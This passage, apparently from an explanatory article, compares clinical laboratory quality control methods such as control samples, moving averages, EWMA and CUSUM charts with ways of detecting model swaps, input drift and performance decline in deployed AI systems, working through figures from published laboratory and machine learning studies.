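Each check then sends five of these prompts, three times each. One prompt would be a poor test because, with an exact tie, three requests return the same token by chance 25% of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is 0.25^5, or about one in a thousand. On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best method that reads only text, a variant of the model equality test, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

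The team also checked 53 endpoints on live services daily for 23 days. It counted a change only if the score stayed below the threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least another four. Like the 10-x rule, this criterion relies on a run of results on one side. Eight endpoints changed. The provider Together AI's changelog confirms one case, in which requests for a Mistral model went to a larger and quite different model. Two other cases may have a similar explanation. The rate is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times that in the earlier study, but the endpoints and thresholds differ, so this is not evidence that providers have become less stable.

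### What fixed probes miss

A fixed prompt tests the served model and the provider's servers. It contains none of the customer's data, so it can't reveal a swapped patient record, a corrupted document, a tool that returns the wrong unit or a gradual change in what users ask. If it goes straight to the endpoint, it also bypasses the customer's instructions and retrieval system. A complete known-answer task for an agent would cover those parts, but it would cost far more than a one-letter prompt with a one-token reply.

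Some changes in the model also go undetected. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which leaves the first token unchanged. They consider such cases rare. In the B3IT tests, they found at least one near-tied prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints, so the method could not be used on the other 22%. For two of those, the interface hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

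A provider could also recognise the test prompts and keep returning a stored copy of the old answer to "x", or send those prompts to the old model. Laboratories have a mild version of this problem, since staff know which tube is the control. Varying the prompts would make evasion harder, but each new prompt needs its own baseline.

Faults that affect only some requests are hard to detect with a small check. In 2025 an infrastructure fault at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak. If such a fault affects requests at random, a check with 15 requests has a 93% chance of encountering it at least once, but on average only two or three answers would come from a faulty server, too few to push an average over its limit. *You've Changed* reports that its larger text samples can reveal a change in the proportions of answers coming from different models.

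An alarm also doesn't indicate whether the change matters. One step of further training is enough to move the log probabilities, but most customers would never notice its effect. In laboratory terms, the probe is extremely precise, but nobody has stated an allowable error for it. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the cheap test to trigger a more thorough investigation. The exam questions would suit that investigation because they cost a few cents per test, which is expensive only when somebody runs them every hour.

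## Running averages of patient results and model inputs

Control samples and fixed prompts can look normal even when there is a problem with patients' samples or customers' data, because they contain neither. Patient-based quality control monitors patients' results instead. Staff can learn almost nothing about an analyser from one patient's sodium result, but the average of the last hundred results hardly changes from day to day if the mix of patients stays the same. If that average does change, the analyser may be at fault.

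Hoffmann and Waid proposed the "average of normals" in 1965. In this method, a laboratory averages only the patient results within the normal range and monitors whether that average changes. Paxton (2020) writes that haematology laboratories have widely used patient-based methods for 40 years, while other laboratories have continued to rely mainly on control samples. More computing power has since made patient-based methods practical for other tests.

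### Block size, weights and truncation

The simplest version is a moving average:

z(t) = [x(t) + x(t − 1) + … + x(t − n + 1)] ÷ n

Here x(t) is the newest result and n is the block size, the number of results in the average. Each new result replaces the oldest one.

The average of n independent results varies √n times less than single results do. If a fault shifts every result by δ SDs of the patients' results, the average moves by δ√n of its own SDs. It therefore reaches a 3 SD control limit when

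n = 9 ÷ δ²

Detecting a shift of 1 SD takes a block of 9 results, half an SD takes 36, and a quarter of an SD takes 144. At these sizes, only about half of the fully shifted blocks exceed the limit. Patient averages need many more results than control samples because this SD includes the differences between patients. Zhou, Loh and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of combining data from multiple instruments on performance*, simulated sodium results with a patient SD of about 4.3 mmol/L on one instrument and an analytical SD of about 1.7. To catch a bias of 1%, or 1.4 mmol/L, their software set block sizes of 80 to 150 results on four simulated instruments, while the formula gives about 100.

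A small block fills with shifted results faster than a large one, so it reveals a large shift sooner. *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control* (Lukić and Ignjatović, 2021) used blocks of 10 results for albumin and 100 for AST, a liver enzyme, at a small outpatient laboratory in Belgrade. In simulations, the albumin average detected a 10% bias after a median of 7 results, and the AST average detected a 20% bias after 55 to 77.

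The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, has no fixed block:

z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)z(t − 1)

In an EWMA with a weight λ of 0.1, the newest result counts for 10% of the average, the one before for 9%, the next for 8.1%, and so on. An EWMA varies about as much as a simple average of (2 − λ) ÷ λ results, which is 19 for a weight of 0.1 and 39 for 0.05. After a sustained shift, an EWMA with a weight of 0.05 covers half the distance to its new level in 14 results and 90% in 45. If the weight is too small, the EWMA can miss errors. For total thyroxine, *Comparative study on the quality control effectiveness of AI-PBRTQC and traditional PBRTQC* reports that an EWMA with a weight of 0.02 detected none of the errors, while one with a weight of 0.03 detected most.

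Extreme results can distort a moving average. One sodium of 190 mmol/L among 25 results near 140 raises the mean by 2, enough to reach the upper limit of 142 in Belgrade. A moving median avoids this because it depends only on the middle of the ranked results. The laboratory can also use truncation, which leaves out results beyond a chosen limit, or winsorising, which replaces them with the limit. With an upper winsorising limit of 150, a sodium of 152 counts as 150.

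When an analyser has a serious fault, it matters whether the laboratory leaves extreme results out of its average or replaces them. The Belgrade laboratory left out creatinine results above 150 μmol/L. If an analyser added 100 μmol/L to every result, most patients' results would exceed 150 and be excluded, so the average would rest on the few that remained. Winsorising would count each of the high results as 150, which would raise the average.

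### Adding up small deviations

A moving average discards old results. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up deviations from the expected mean, so that many small deviations in one direction eventually raise an alarm. It keeps one sum for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

S⁺(t) = max(0, S⁺(t − 1) + x(t) − μ − k)

S⁻(t) = max(0, S⁻(t − 1) + μ − x(t) − k)

Here μ is the expected mean and k is an allowance, often half an SD, that keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Either sum triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h, commonly 4 SD.

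Suppose a laboratory calculates a separate sodium average for each day. The averages have an expected mean of 140 mmol/L and an SD of 1 mmol/L, so k is 0.5 and h is 4. A fault then raises the averages by about 1 mmol/L.

| Day | Average | Average − 140 − 0.5 | Upward sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 140.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 141.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 140.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 141.8 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
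| 6 | 140.7 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 141.3 | 0.8 | 4.5 (alarm) |

None of the seven averages is even 2 SD from the mean, so a chart with 3 SD limits would have shown nothing unusual.

For independent, normally distributed values, 3 SD limits raise a false alarm about once every 370 values and take about 44 values to detect a shift of 1 SD. A CUSUM with a threshold of 4 SD detects that shift after about 8 values but raises a false alarm about every 168. With a threshold of 5 SD, it takes about 10 values and raises a false alarm about every 465, so it detects the shift sooner than 3 SD limits and raises fewer false alarms. For a shift of 3 SD, the CUSUM is no faster, since either chart needs only two or three values.

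### How many results pass before the alarm

Real faults are too rare for a proper test of these methods, so researchers take results from a fault-free period, add an error to all results from some point on, and count how many of those results it takes to trigger the alarm. In *Recommendation for performance verification of patient-based real-time quality control*, Loh, Bietenbeck and colleagues describe verifying and documenting a method's performance as a key step before routine use.

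Much of the recent work tries to remove the predictable differences between patients before averaging. A creatinine of 300 μmol/L is ordinary on a kidney ward and alarming in a routine health check. In 2021 Duan's team in Shanghai used regression to predict each result from the patient's sex, diagnosis, department and inpatient or outpatient status. They then monitored what the prediction left unexplained. Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria (2024), in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)*, report the average number of patients affected before detection, for a constant error as large as the allowable error:

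| Test | Allowable error | Best method without regression | Best method with regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 2% | 83.4 | 56.5 |
| Chloride | 5% | 11.0 | 7.5 |
| ALT (a liver enzyme) | 16% | 126.0 | 51.5 |
| Creatinine | 12% | 199.8 | 56.2 |

The delay fell by about a third for sodium and chloride and by almost three quarters for creatinine. The larger drop for creatinine makes sense, because creatinine varies much more from patient to patient, whereas the body keeps sodium within a narrow range in nearly everyone. None of the methods was good at detecting random errors in individual results. A neural network can replace the regression, as in *A Comparative Study of the Clinical Laboratory Quality Control Performance* (2026), which covers tumour markers.

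An earlier method, published by Sampson and colleagues in 2016, predicted each of 14 chemistry results from the other 13 in the same specimen. It converted the discrepancy between the predicted and measured results into a probability of error and ran a CUSUM on the probabilities, restarting at midnight. According to Lorde and colleagues, it detected 98% of simulated albumin errors when it also accounted for time of day and day of the week, and 61% when it did not. The team set the thresholds for a specificity of 90%. If that means one false alarm per test every ten days, a laboratory running all 14 tests would average more than one false alarm a day.

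Lorde and colleagues report that a team led by Zhou (not the Zhou of the sodium simulation) trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 956,000 results from five chemistry tests. The model needed an average of 8 to 22 results to detect a bias, compared with 50 to more than 1,000 for four older methods.

These figures look almost too good. The shift tested, called a "critical bias", was a quarter of the combined natural variation within and between people. By the formula above, detecting a shift of a quarter of an SD with a simple average takes about 144 results, which fits the range for the older methods. With 22 results, the shift is only 1.2 times the SD of the average, and with 8 it is 0.7 times. The forest must therefore have used more information than the average level, used data with much of the variation removed, or raised more false alarms than a laboratory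 would accept. The review gives areas under the curve of 0.98 to 0.99 for the forest, but these summarize performance across all possible thresholds, so they do not settle the question.

Another machine learning model covered ten laboratory tests, with training data from eight hospitals and evaluation data from three others. It outperformed a plain EWMA on nine of the tests, but for the red blood cell count its median delay was longer, at 2,460 results compared with 2,298 for the EWMA.

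Results also depend on the size of the injected error. Zhaxi, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared moving averages, moving quantiles and EWMA in *Comparison of EWMA, MA, and MQ Under a Unified PBRTQC Framework*, using six thyroid and clotting tests with biases of 10% to 90%. All three methods generally detected at least 85% of the errors, with false positive rates below 0.2%. For five of the six tests, the best EWMA weight was 0.9, which means hardly any averaging. That weight suits errors large enough to show up in a few results, but the finding gives little evidence about the small shifts that laboratories want these methods to detect.

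Two details of the scoring make the methods look better than they are. Zhaxi and colleagues selected settings using a score that gave a weight of 0.999 to avoiding false positives and 0.0005 to sensitivity. A method that never raised an alarm would score at least 0.9985, so the reported scores of about 0.99 are not evidence that the methods detect problems. A later selection step did consider sensitivity separately. The EWMA also needed five consecutive results beyond the limits to raise an alarm, but the team dated the alarm to the first of them. In live use, the reported delays of 0 to 7 results would be four results longer.

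### Grouping departments and comparing instruments

Regression needs a diagnosis and other details for each patient. A cruder way to reduce the variation is to leave out departments with unusual patients. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program*, tried this on 384,730 creatinine results from three identical analysers in a Beijing hospital. A clustering algorithm grouped 144 departments by the mean and SD of their results. The team kept the 124 with low means and excluded the rest, including nephrology and intensive care.

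As a second step, they calculated an EWMA for each analyser and divided analyser A's average by analyser B's. Since the analysers receive similar patients at the same time, a change in the patients should largely cancel out, while a fault in one analyser should move the ratio away from 1.

To test the programmes, the team added 5.28 or 10.56 μmol/L to analyser A's results from a random time each day until midnight. These offsets are about 7% and 15% of a typical result of 72 μmol/L, and the allowable error is 12%. The table shows the share of results that coincided with an alarm.

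| Programme | Smaller offset: during fault | Smaller offset: no fault | Larger offset: during fault | Larger offset: no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital, one analyser | 6.8% | 6.0% | 27.1% | 6.9% |
| Selected departments, one analyser | 15.6% | 5.0% | 61.0% | 5.5% |
| Selected departments, ratio of A to B | 28.8% | 11.6% | 70.2% | 27.9% |

The whole-hospital programme was practically useless for detecting the smaller offset, because it raised alarms almost as often without a fault as with one. The ratio was more sensitive and faster, with a median delay of 20 results instead of 34. For the larger offset, selecting departments achieved most of the improvement without the extra false alarms. Some of the ratio's false alarms occurred because results affected by the previous day's fault were still in the average after midnight. But its false-alarm rate was nearly 28%, and Wei and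 colleagues warn that staff may stop trusting the alarms.

The benefit of selecting departments also depends on the control limits. The table uses limits that the team recalculated for that comparison. With the original limits, the same programme flagged only 5.3% of results during the smaller fault and 36.7% during the larger one, with about 2% false alarms. Even the larger offset moves the average only from 71.9 to 82.4, just below the upper warning limit of 82.6, so random variation must push the average over the limit to trigger an alarm.

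The ratio would also miss a bad batch of reagent that affected all three analysers equally, since they used the same batches and the ratio would stay at 1. Ratios complement each analyser's charts and require at least two analysers with similar patients.

Pooling results from several analysers into one chart provides more data but can greatly delay the detection of bias. In their sodium simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared separate limits for four instruments with common limits from the combined results. One instrument's own limits were 139.0 to 140.9 mmol/L, while the common limits were 136.1 to 140.8 mmol/L, because the instruments served slightly different patients. A bias of −2% on that instrument took fewer than 100 results to detect with its own limits and 1,922 with the common limits.

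The same mistake is easy to make with a deployed model. If one chart covers a feature from ten hospitals, the differences between hospitals widen the control limits, and a unit error at one hospital affects only a tenth of the data. A separate chart for each hospital would be more sensitive, but each chart would receive fewer inputs, and having more charts would produce more false alarms.

### Patient averages in live use

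Lukić and Ignjatović ran their averages live for six months in 2019, alongside the usual control samples. They set the control limits at the highest and lowest averages from a fault-free period to avoid false alarms. Only one biochemist could see the alarms, so they did not disrupt routine work.

The system calculated 73,059 averages for ten tests and raised 17 alarms (0.023% of the averages), fewer than one a week. Lukić and Ignjatović attribute 65% of the alarms to preanalytical causes and 12% to analytical causes, and found no cause for the rest. Their preanalytical category is broad and includes alarms caused by low albumin in two pregnant women and by truly extreme cholesterol or creatinine in several patients. Only two alarms were caused by faulty specimens. One specimen was diluted with saline, and the other had very fatty serum.

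Both analytical alarms concerned sodium. The control samples were within their limits but had shifted by 0.5 SD and 0.4 SD. Staff recalibrated the analyser and remeasured that day's specimens, and no result changed by more than the allowable 4 mmol/L, so neither shift was large enough to matter to a patient. In all, 4 of the 17 alarms pointed to a real problem, a positive predictive value of 24%. At this rate the false alarms are a small burden, but the number of faults the averages missed is unknown.

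Patient results revealed a far more serious fault at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. In *Application and insights on patient-based real-time quality control*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined a test for thyroid peroxidase antibodies, which the body produces in autoimmune thyroid disease. Most people have low values and a few have very high ones, so averages work badly. The team instead calculated the daily positivity rate, the share of results at or above 60 IU/mL.

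Before June 2024, about 30% of hospital patients and 11% of people at routine health checks tested positive. The rates rose to 46% and 30% in June, and to 61% and 53% in July. Staff measured control samples at two concentrations twice a day and checked them with Westgard rules, and the results stayed within their limits. The laboratory had also tested specimens from ten patients with the old and new reagent batches when it changed batches, and the comparison had passed. The cause was small clots in the reagent and large differences between vials. The laboratory replaced the batch, recalled reports and retested patients.

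If the usual rates had continued, the two months would have produced roughly 7,500 fewer positive results. The analysis was retrospective, so it did not measure a detection delay, but a live chart would probably have raised an alarm within days. The upper limit for hospital patients was 38.3%, about 1 SD below the June average, so if the daily rates were roughly normally distributed, they exceeded the limit on about five days in six.

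Ma and colleagues calculated the limits from nine months of daily rates. A simple formula for a proportion p among n results gives almost the same answer:

p ± 3√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With a rate of 30% and about 300 results a day, the formula gives limits of 22% and 38%, close to the team's 21.2% and 38.3%, so nearly all the normal day-to-day variation was due to chance. The formula works for any yes-or-no property of a model's inputs, such as whether a field is missing. This kind of chart would have been a good way to monitor the troponin feature that disappeared at the Mayo Clinic.

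Neither case justifies abandoning control samples. Patient averages need a steady supply of results, and according to CAP Today, hospitals' evening and weekend patients push the averages out of limits without any analytical fault. Combining the two methods may save work, though. In *Improving the efficiency of quality control in clinical laboratory*, Duan, Badrick and colleagues calculated from historical data that adding regression-adjusted patient monitoring could reduce the number of quality control events by up to 45% for ALT.

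Better filtering of patients also changes which alerts appear. At the seven Chinese hospitals that monitored blood counts, Song and colleagues used clustering to exclude about 47% of results as atypical. Compared with a conventional moving average, this method reduced EWMA alerts from 92 to 69 but increased alerts from the 3 SD rule from 64 to 84, so the total hardly changed.

### Control charts on a stream of images

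Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the same charts to the inputs of medical imaging models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024). They looked for out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those a model was trained on. Simple statistics such as average brightness could not separate chest X-rays from other images, so they used neural networks to convert each image into a list of features.

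They averaged the features of all the training images and measured how closely each new image's features matched that average. Their main measure was cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

A and B are the two lists of features. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The team also tried the Mahalanobis distance, the square root of Hotelling's T². An image raised an alarm if its value was more than 3 SD from the mean for the training images.

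One task was to detect CT slices in the wrong plane. Many models are designed for axial slices, which cut the body horizontally, and may fail on others. The team compared three ways to obtain the features. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels, caught 1.4% of the wrong-plane slices with cosine similarity and 0.3% with the Mahalanobis distance. Two networks trained on labelled examples of both correct and wrong planes caught about 98%, but they also flagged between 12% and 17% of the correct slices.

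The autoencoder's specificity was about 99% because it flagged almost nothing. Its features placed right and wrong slices at similar distances from the training average, which no choice of control chart can fix. The labelled networks flagged too many correct images. If values are normally distributed, 3 SD limits should flag 0.27% of correct images, but the actual rate was about 50 times that. Limits set from training images evidently did not fit new images of the same kind.

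The chest X-ray task was more realistic because the team assumed that nobody knew in advance what the wrong images would look like. The best network had learned only to distinguish healthy from abnormal chests, but it caught 98.4% of images that were not chest X-rays, such as CT scans and X-rays of bones, with a specificity of 99.1%. An earlier draft, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), gives the accuracy as 0.995 in the text and 0.95 in a table. Neither can be right, since accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity. The published version leaves out the accuracy figure.

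Subtler differences were harder to detect. When children's X-rays were mixed in with those of adults, sensitivity and specificity both dropped to about 85%. The method also flagged 85% of the chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, at a specificity of 83%. The usefulness of these alarms would depend on whether the model performs worse on those images.

To test the charts over time, the team simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In the CT simulation, up to 1% of each day's slices were in the wrong plane during the first 30 days, and 3% to 5% from day 31. The team plotted each day's average similarity on a 3 SD chart and a CUSUM chart.

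The CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. In the draft, the 3 SD chart first reacted on day 37, and the following days were well within the limits. In the published version, it reacted on day 34, about a day after the CUSUM, and most later days were close to the limit. The CUSUM's advantage in this simulation is therefore much smaller than the draft suggests. In the chest X-ray simulation, where the share of wrong images rose to 2–4%, the CUSUM reacted on the day of the change, while the 3 SD chart approached its limit without a clear alarm.

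The comparison may also understate the performance of the 3 SD chart. Zamzmi and colleagues describe limits based on the SD of individual images, and apply them to both single images and daily averages. The average of 100 independent images has an SD only a tenth as large as that of a single image. If the team did use the same limits for daily averages, limits based on the SD of those averages would have detected a change sooner.

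According to the draft, the CUSUM raised no false alarms in the CT and chest X-ray simulations with any of the four allowances the team used. But 30 fault-free days are limited evidence, because a chart that averaged one false alarm every ten days would still have about a 4% chance of raising none in that time. When the team added children's X-rays, the CUSUM did raise false alarms before the change.

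A daily average is also poorly suited to finding a few wrong images among many correct ones, because the correct ones dilute the signal. In the CT simulation, a two-day delay means about 8 wrong slices in 200. The single-image check would have caught nearly all 8 immediately, but with about 15 false alarms a day. For chest X-rays, the single-image check is clearly preferable because it raises about three correct alarms and one false alarm on a day with three wrong images. Counting the flagged images each day, as Peking Union counted its positive results, would combine the two methods.

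### What happens on real input streams

Sudden changes like the one on day 31 can happen, for example, when somebody alters a scanner's export settings, but models often decline slowly. Zamzmi and colleagues cite an analysis of 32 datasets from four industries in which 91% of models lost performance as they aged. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths in hospital stayed effective for more than a year before gradually declining. These studies show that drift is common and often slow, but because they measured performance on historical records, they don't show how soon a chart of the inputs would detect it.

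Some of this decline would not appear on such a chart. Guan and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. If a new guideline alters the diagnosis for patients with the same test results, the inputs do not change. Over nine years, seven models that predicted kidney injury still ranked patients well by risk, but their probabilities became less accurate, partly because the relationship between inputs and correct answers had changed. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM charts to the performance of imaging models. These charts can show a decline that input charts miss, but they require correct answers for at least some of the images.

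The Mayo Clinic monitored the real input stream of its palliative care model, but it used neither a CUSUM nor an EWMA, and the error log contains no detection or false alarm rate. The table compares this model and the FDA simulation with the laboratory studies.

| Setting | Fault | Volume | Detection delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, ten tests (Lukić and Ignjatović) | Whatever occurred in six months | About 20 to 120 results per test per day | Unknown | 13 of 17 alarms had no confirmed fault |
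| Beijing, creatinine, A–B ratio (Wei and colleagues) | Constant offset added to real results | About 370 results per analyser per day | Median of 20 results for the smaller offset | 11.6% of fault-free results |
| Peking Union, antibodies (Ma and colleagues) | Real reagent fault | About 300 hospital patients a day | Not measured; probably days with a live chart | Not reported |
| FDA, CT slices (Zamzmi and colleagues) | Wrong-plane slices mixed into public data | 100 images a day | 2 days, or about 200 images | None in 30 days |
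| Mayo Clinic, palliative care model | Real faults in the data pipeline | About 80,000 calls a day | Unknown | About 6 of 126 features expected at each check |

The delays are not directly comparable because the studies differ in the size of the fault and the number of false alarms allowed. A programme with more false alarms will appear to detect faults faster, because some of those alarms will happen to fall just after a fault begins.

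A busy model can collect enough values to detect a small shift much sooner than a small laboratory can. To detect a shift of a quarter of an SD, a simple average needs about 144 independent values. Collecting them would take a week in Belgrade, with about 20 albumin results a day, but less than three minutes at 80,000 calls a day. However, many of those calls presumably concern the same inpatients, whose data change little from one call to the next, so values from 144 calls provide far less information than values from 144 patients. A team could use one value per patient per day, or calculate the limits from the variation between whole days, as Ma and colleagues did.

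The laboratory studies have more realistic baseline data, because they add errors to real patients' results in their original order. The FDA team took its images from public collections and acknowledges the lack of real timestamps as a limitation. The injected errors are artificial in both fields. Most are a constant offset or a fixed share of wrong images starting at one moment, whereas the clots at Peking Union affected some vials more than others. There the SD of the daily positivity rate among hospital patients rose from 2.9 percentage points to 7.8 in June and 12.0 in July. A chart of that variation would also have revealed the fault, but a simulation that only adds a constant to every result cannot test whether such a chart is useful.

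## Baselines that change for legitimate reasons

Control limits are useful only if the baseline period was free of faults and the process normally stays the same. A laboratory can largely ensure both, but the team behind a deployed model often can't, because many changes in the model's inputs have nothing to do with faults.

### How a laboratory resets its limits

Before a batch of control material runs out, staff measure the next batch alongside it for several weeks to establish the new batch's mean. A new reagent lot is harder to handle because controls and patients' specimens may respond to it differently, so staff measure the controls and a set of patients' specimens with both the old and new lots.

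| Patients' specimens | Controls | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Same with both lots | Same | Keep the limits |
| Same with both lots | Shifted | Set a new mean for the controls |
| Shifted | Shifted | Reject the lot or recalibrate, and keep the limits |
| Shifted | Same | Reject the lot or recalibrate; the controls cannot show this error |

Suppose a new lot leaves patients' potassium results unchanged but raises the Chengdu hospital's lower control from 4.00 to 4.06 mmol/L, with the same SD of 0.04. The old upper 2 SD limit of 4.08 is then half an SD above the new mean, so about 31% of sound measurements would exceed it. Staff move the mean to 4.06 but usually keep the old SD at first, because a handful of measurements is too few to estimate a new one well.

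Calibration is meant to bring the method back to the same values, so the controls should return to their old mean and the limits should stay the same. Moving the limits after every calibration would hide bad calibrations.

A properly run method should give stable control results while the control material, reagent lot and calibration stay the same. The laboratory decides when to change them and records the date, so an unexplained shift is a good reason to look for a fault. A shift in patient averages is a much weaker reason, because they also change when different patients come in at weekends.

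### Users, seasons and upstream software

A model's inputs depend on people and systems that its team doesn't control. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, describe models at Meta whose inputs differ between day and night and between weekdays and weekends, and jump on shopping days such as Black Friday. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports that predictions in hospitals can fail after a change in disease prevalence, a new treatment guideline or a switch of laboratory hardware.

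The same alarm can have different causes. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose logs show a sudden drop in visits by younger users. A marketing campaign may be attracting older shoppers, in which case the engineer can wait. A competitor's sale may have drawn the younger ones away, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have made an unannounced change to the data format, in which case the pipeline needs repair. The engineer cannot tell which of these happened from the statistics of that one feature.

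If a supplier announces a new version of the upstream software, the team can run the same stored records through both versions, just as laboratory staff compare two reagent lots. The team has no such test for a change in the users.

For language models, Xie also lists changes in the retrieved documents, the tools and the rules for refusing requests as reasons a baseline may change. Xie suggests that if an alarm reflects a lasting change, a team may have to suspend its guarantees about the model's reliability and rebuild them under the new conditions. This is like a laboratory reset, except that the team may not know when the change began.

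### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

A *covariate shift* is a change in the inputs alone. A change only in how the inputs relate to the correct answers is *concept drift*, in the strict sense that Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) use in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

Suppose a model predicts at admission which patients will need treatment for high potassium, and its accuracy is 95% both for patients under 65 and for older patients. A nursing home opens nearby, and the share of older patients rises from 40% to 60%. With 400 patients a day, a daily chart of that share has 3 SD limits of about 33% and 47%, so it raises an alarm at once, even though the model's accuracy is still 95%.

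Suppose the patients stay the same but the hospital lowers its treatment threshold from 5.5 to 5.0 mmol/L. If 8% of patients have values between the two thresholds, the model's accuracy for them drops from 95% to 5%. Its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 87.8%, but charts of the inputs show no change.

A covariate shift can also reduce accuracy. If the model were right for only 85% of older patients, the nursing home would lower the model's overall accuracy from 91% to 89%. In experiments with artificially induced drift, *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) found that a change in the inputs alone significantly reduced accuracy for nearly all the models and datasets tested. But Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, cite a study in which drift raised the error only marginally on real-world datasets.

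### How often a drift alarm meant a worse model

Some alarms do not even reflect a change in the inputs. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew daily batches at random from one fixed dataset, so that nothing could drift, and counted the days with an alarm. One of the detectors was the population stability index (PSI), which credit scorers use widely. It sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share of the new batch in each bin, aᵢ, with the baseline's share, bᵢ:

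PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ bᵢ)

With the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12.2 days with batches of 150 and on 1.6 days with batches of 200. The threshold is the same for every batch size, but the PSI produced by chance is larger in small batches. With ten bins and a large baseline, it averages about 9 ÷ n for a batch of n records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200.

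Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows, substantially reduces false alarms. The published counts don't support this, since they are identical with and without the correction.

It is harder to measure whether a real change that triggers an alarm has also made the model worse, because someone has to know the correct answers. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. Their detector, which combined features of the images with the model's outputs, detected the first wave of COVID-19, though with a delay. The model's average AUC over 14 findings hardly changed. It also stayed fairly stable in most tests where the team artificially changed the mix of patients.

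An average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them, and the scores for individual findings changed more than the average. Kore and colleagues therefore treat a drift alarm as a reason to re-evaluate a model, which seems right. But the alarm may come late. Even with 4,000 images, the detector in one test did not react until the share of men had risen by 40%, and with 500 images it never reacted. A small radiology provider may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

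Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a model that predicts deaths among inpatients at seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. Any laboratory would reset its limits after such a change, but the detector found no shift. It did detect one when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). After both of these changes, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower.

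In this study, the alarms matched losses in accuracy fairly well. One likely reason is that the detector monitored the model's predictions instead of the raw inputs, so it would not respond to changes that did not affect the predictions. The team also compared many diagnostic groups, so some of the larger drops may be due to chance.

Shankar and colleagues come closest to measuring the positive predictive value of drift alarms. They used about a month of data from each of two Instagram models with at least 20,000 features, and marked as bad the days when the model's error or calibration worsened or clicks fell sharply. They then set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the bad days and compared the share of alarms that were correct. On average, the share for their own method, GATE, was 2.9 times that of an earlier method on one dataset and 1.3 times on the other.

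A detector that raised an alarm every day would catch every bad day. Bad days made up between 17% and 33% of the first dataset, depending on the definition, and between 44% and 59% of the second. At 17%, a month has only about five bad days, so one or two false alarms change these ratios a lot.

Most benchmarks avoid live data because nobody knows when real drift began. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffle real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inject changes at known points. This allows a fair comparison of detectors, but shuffling also removes the weekly and seasonal patterns that cause many harmless alarms.

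If a system responds to alarms automatically, a false alarm can worsen its predictions as well as waste staff time. Vaquet and Hinder let three kinds of model learn continuously from synthetic data and reset them whenever a detector raised an alarm. More false alarms were associated with higher prediction error in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with lower error in only two. Resetting helped when the drift was severe. On one dataset with mild drift, the models did worse when the detector found the drift than when it missed it, probably because each reset discarded knowledge that was still useful.

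### Adjusting for known causes

If the team knows why the inputs vary, it can calculate separate limits for each situation. Suppose a feature averages 100 on weekdays and 140 at weekends. The previous seven days have a mean of 111 and an SD of 19.5, so the 3 SD limits are about 53 and 170. A fault that cut Tuesday's value from 100 to 60 would go unnoticed. Limits calculated from weekdays alone would catch it, unless weekdays also vary a great deal.

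GATE handles this without a calendar. It first groups features that tend to move together, so that one cause doesn't set off hundreds of alarms. It then summarises each day and compares the new day with the most similar earlier days instead of the average of all earlier days. A normal Saturday therefore shouldn't raise an alarm if it resembles some earlier Saturdays. The method took at least a week to produce meaningful alarms, and it was tested on a month of summer data, which cannot show how well it would work at Christmas.

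Some legitimate causes of change can be identified only from records outside the data, such as a list of marketing campaigns or a log of software releases. Leest and colleagues report that engineers often keep this knowledge in chat messages and personal notes, where other teams can't find it. Setting separate control limits for each condition also leaves less baseline data for each set of limits, and an annual event supplies only one example a year.

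### Testing only for harmful change

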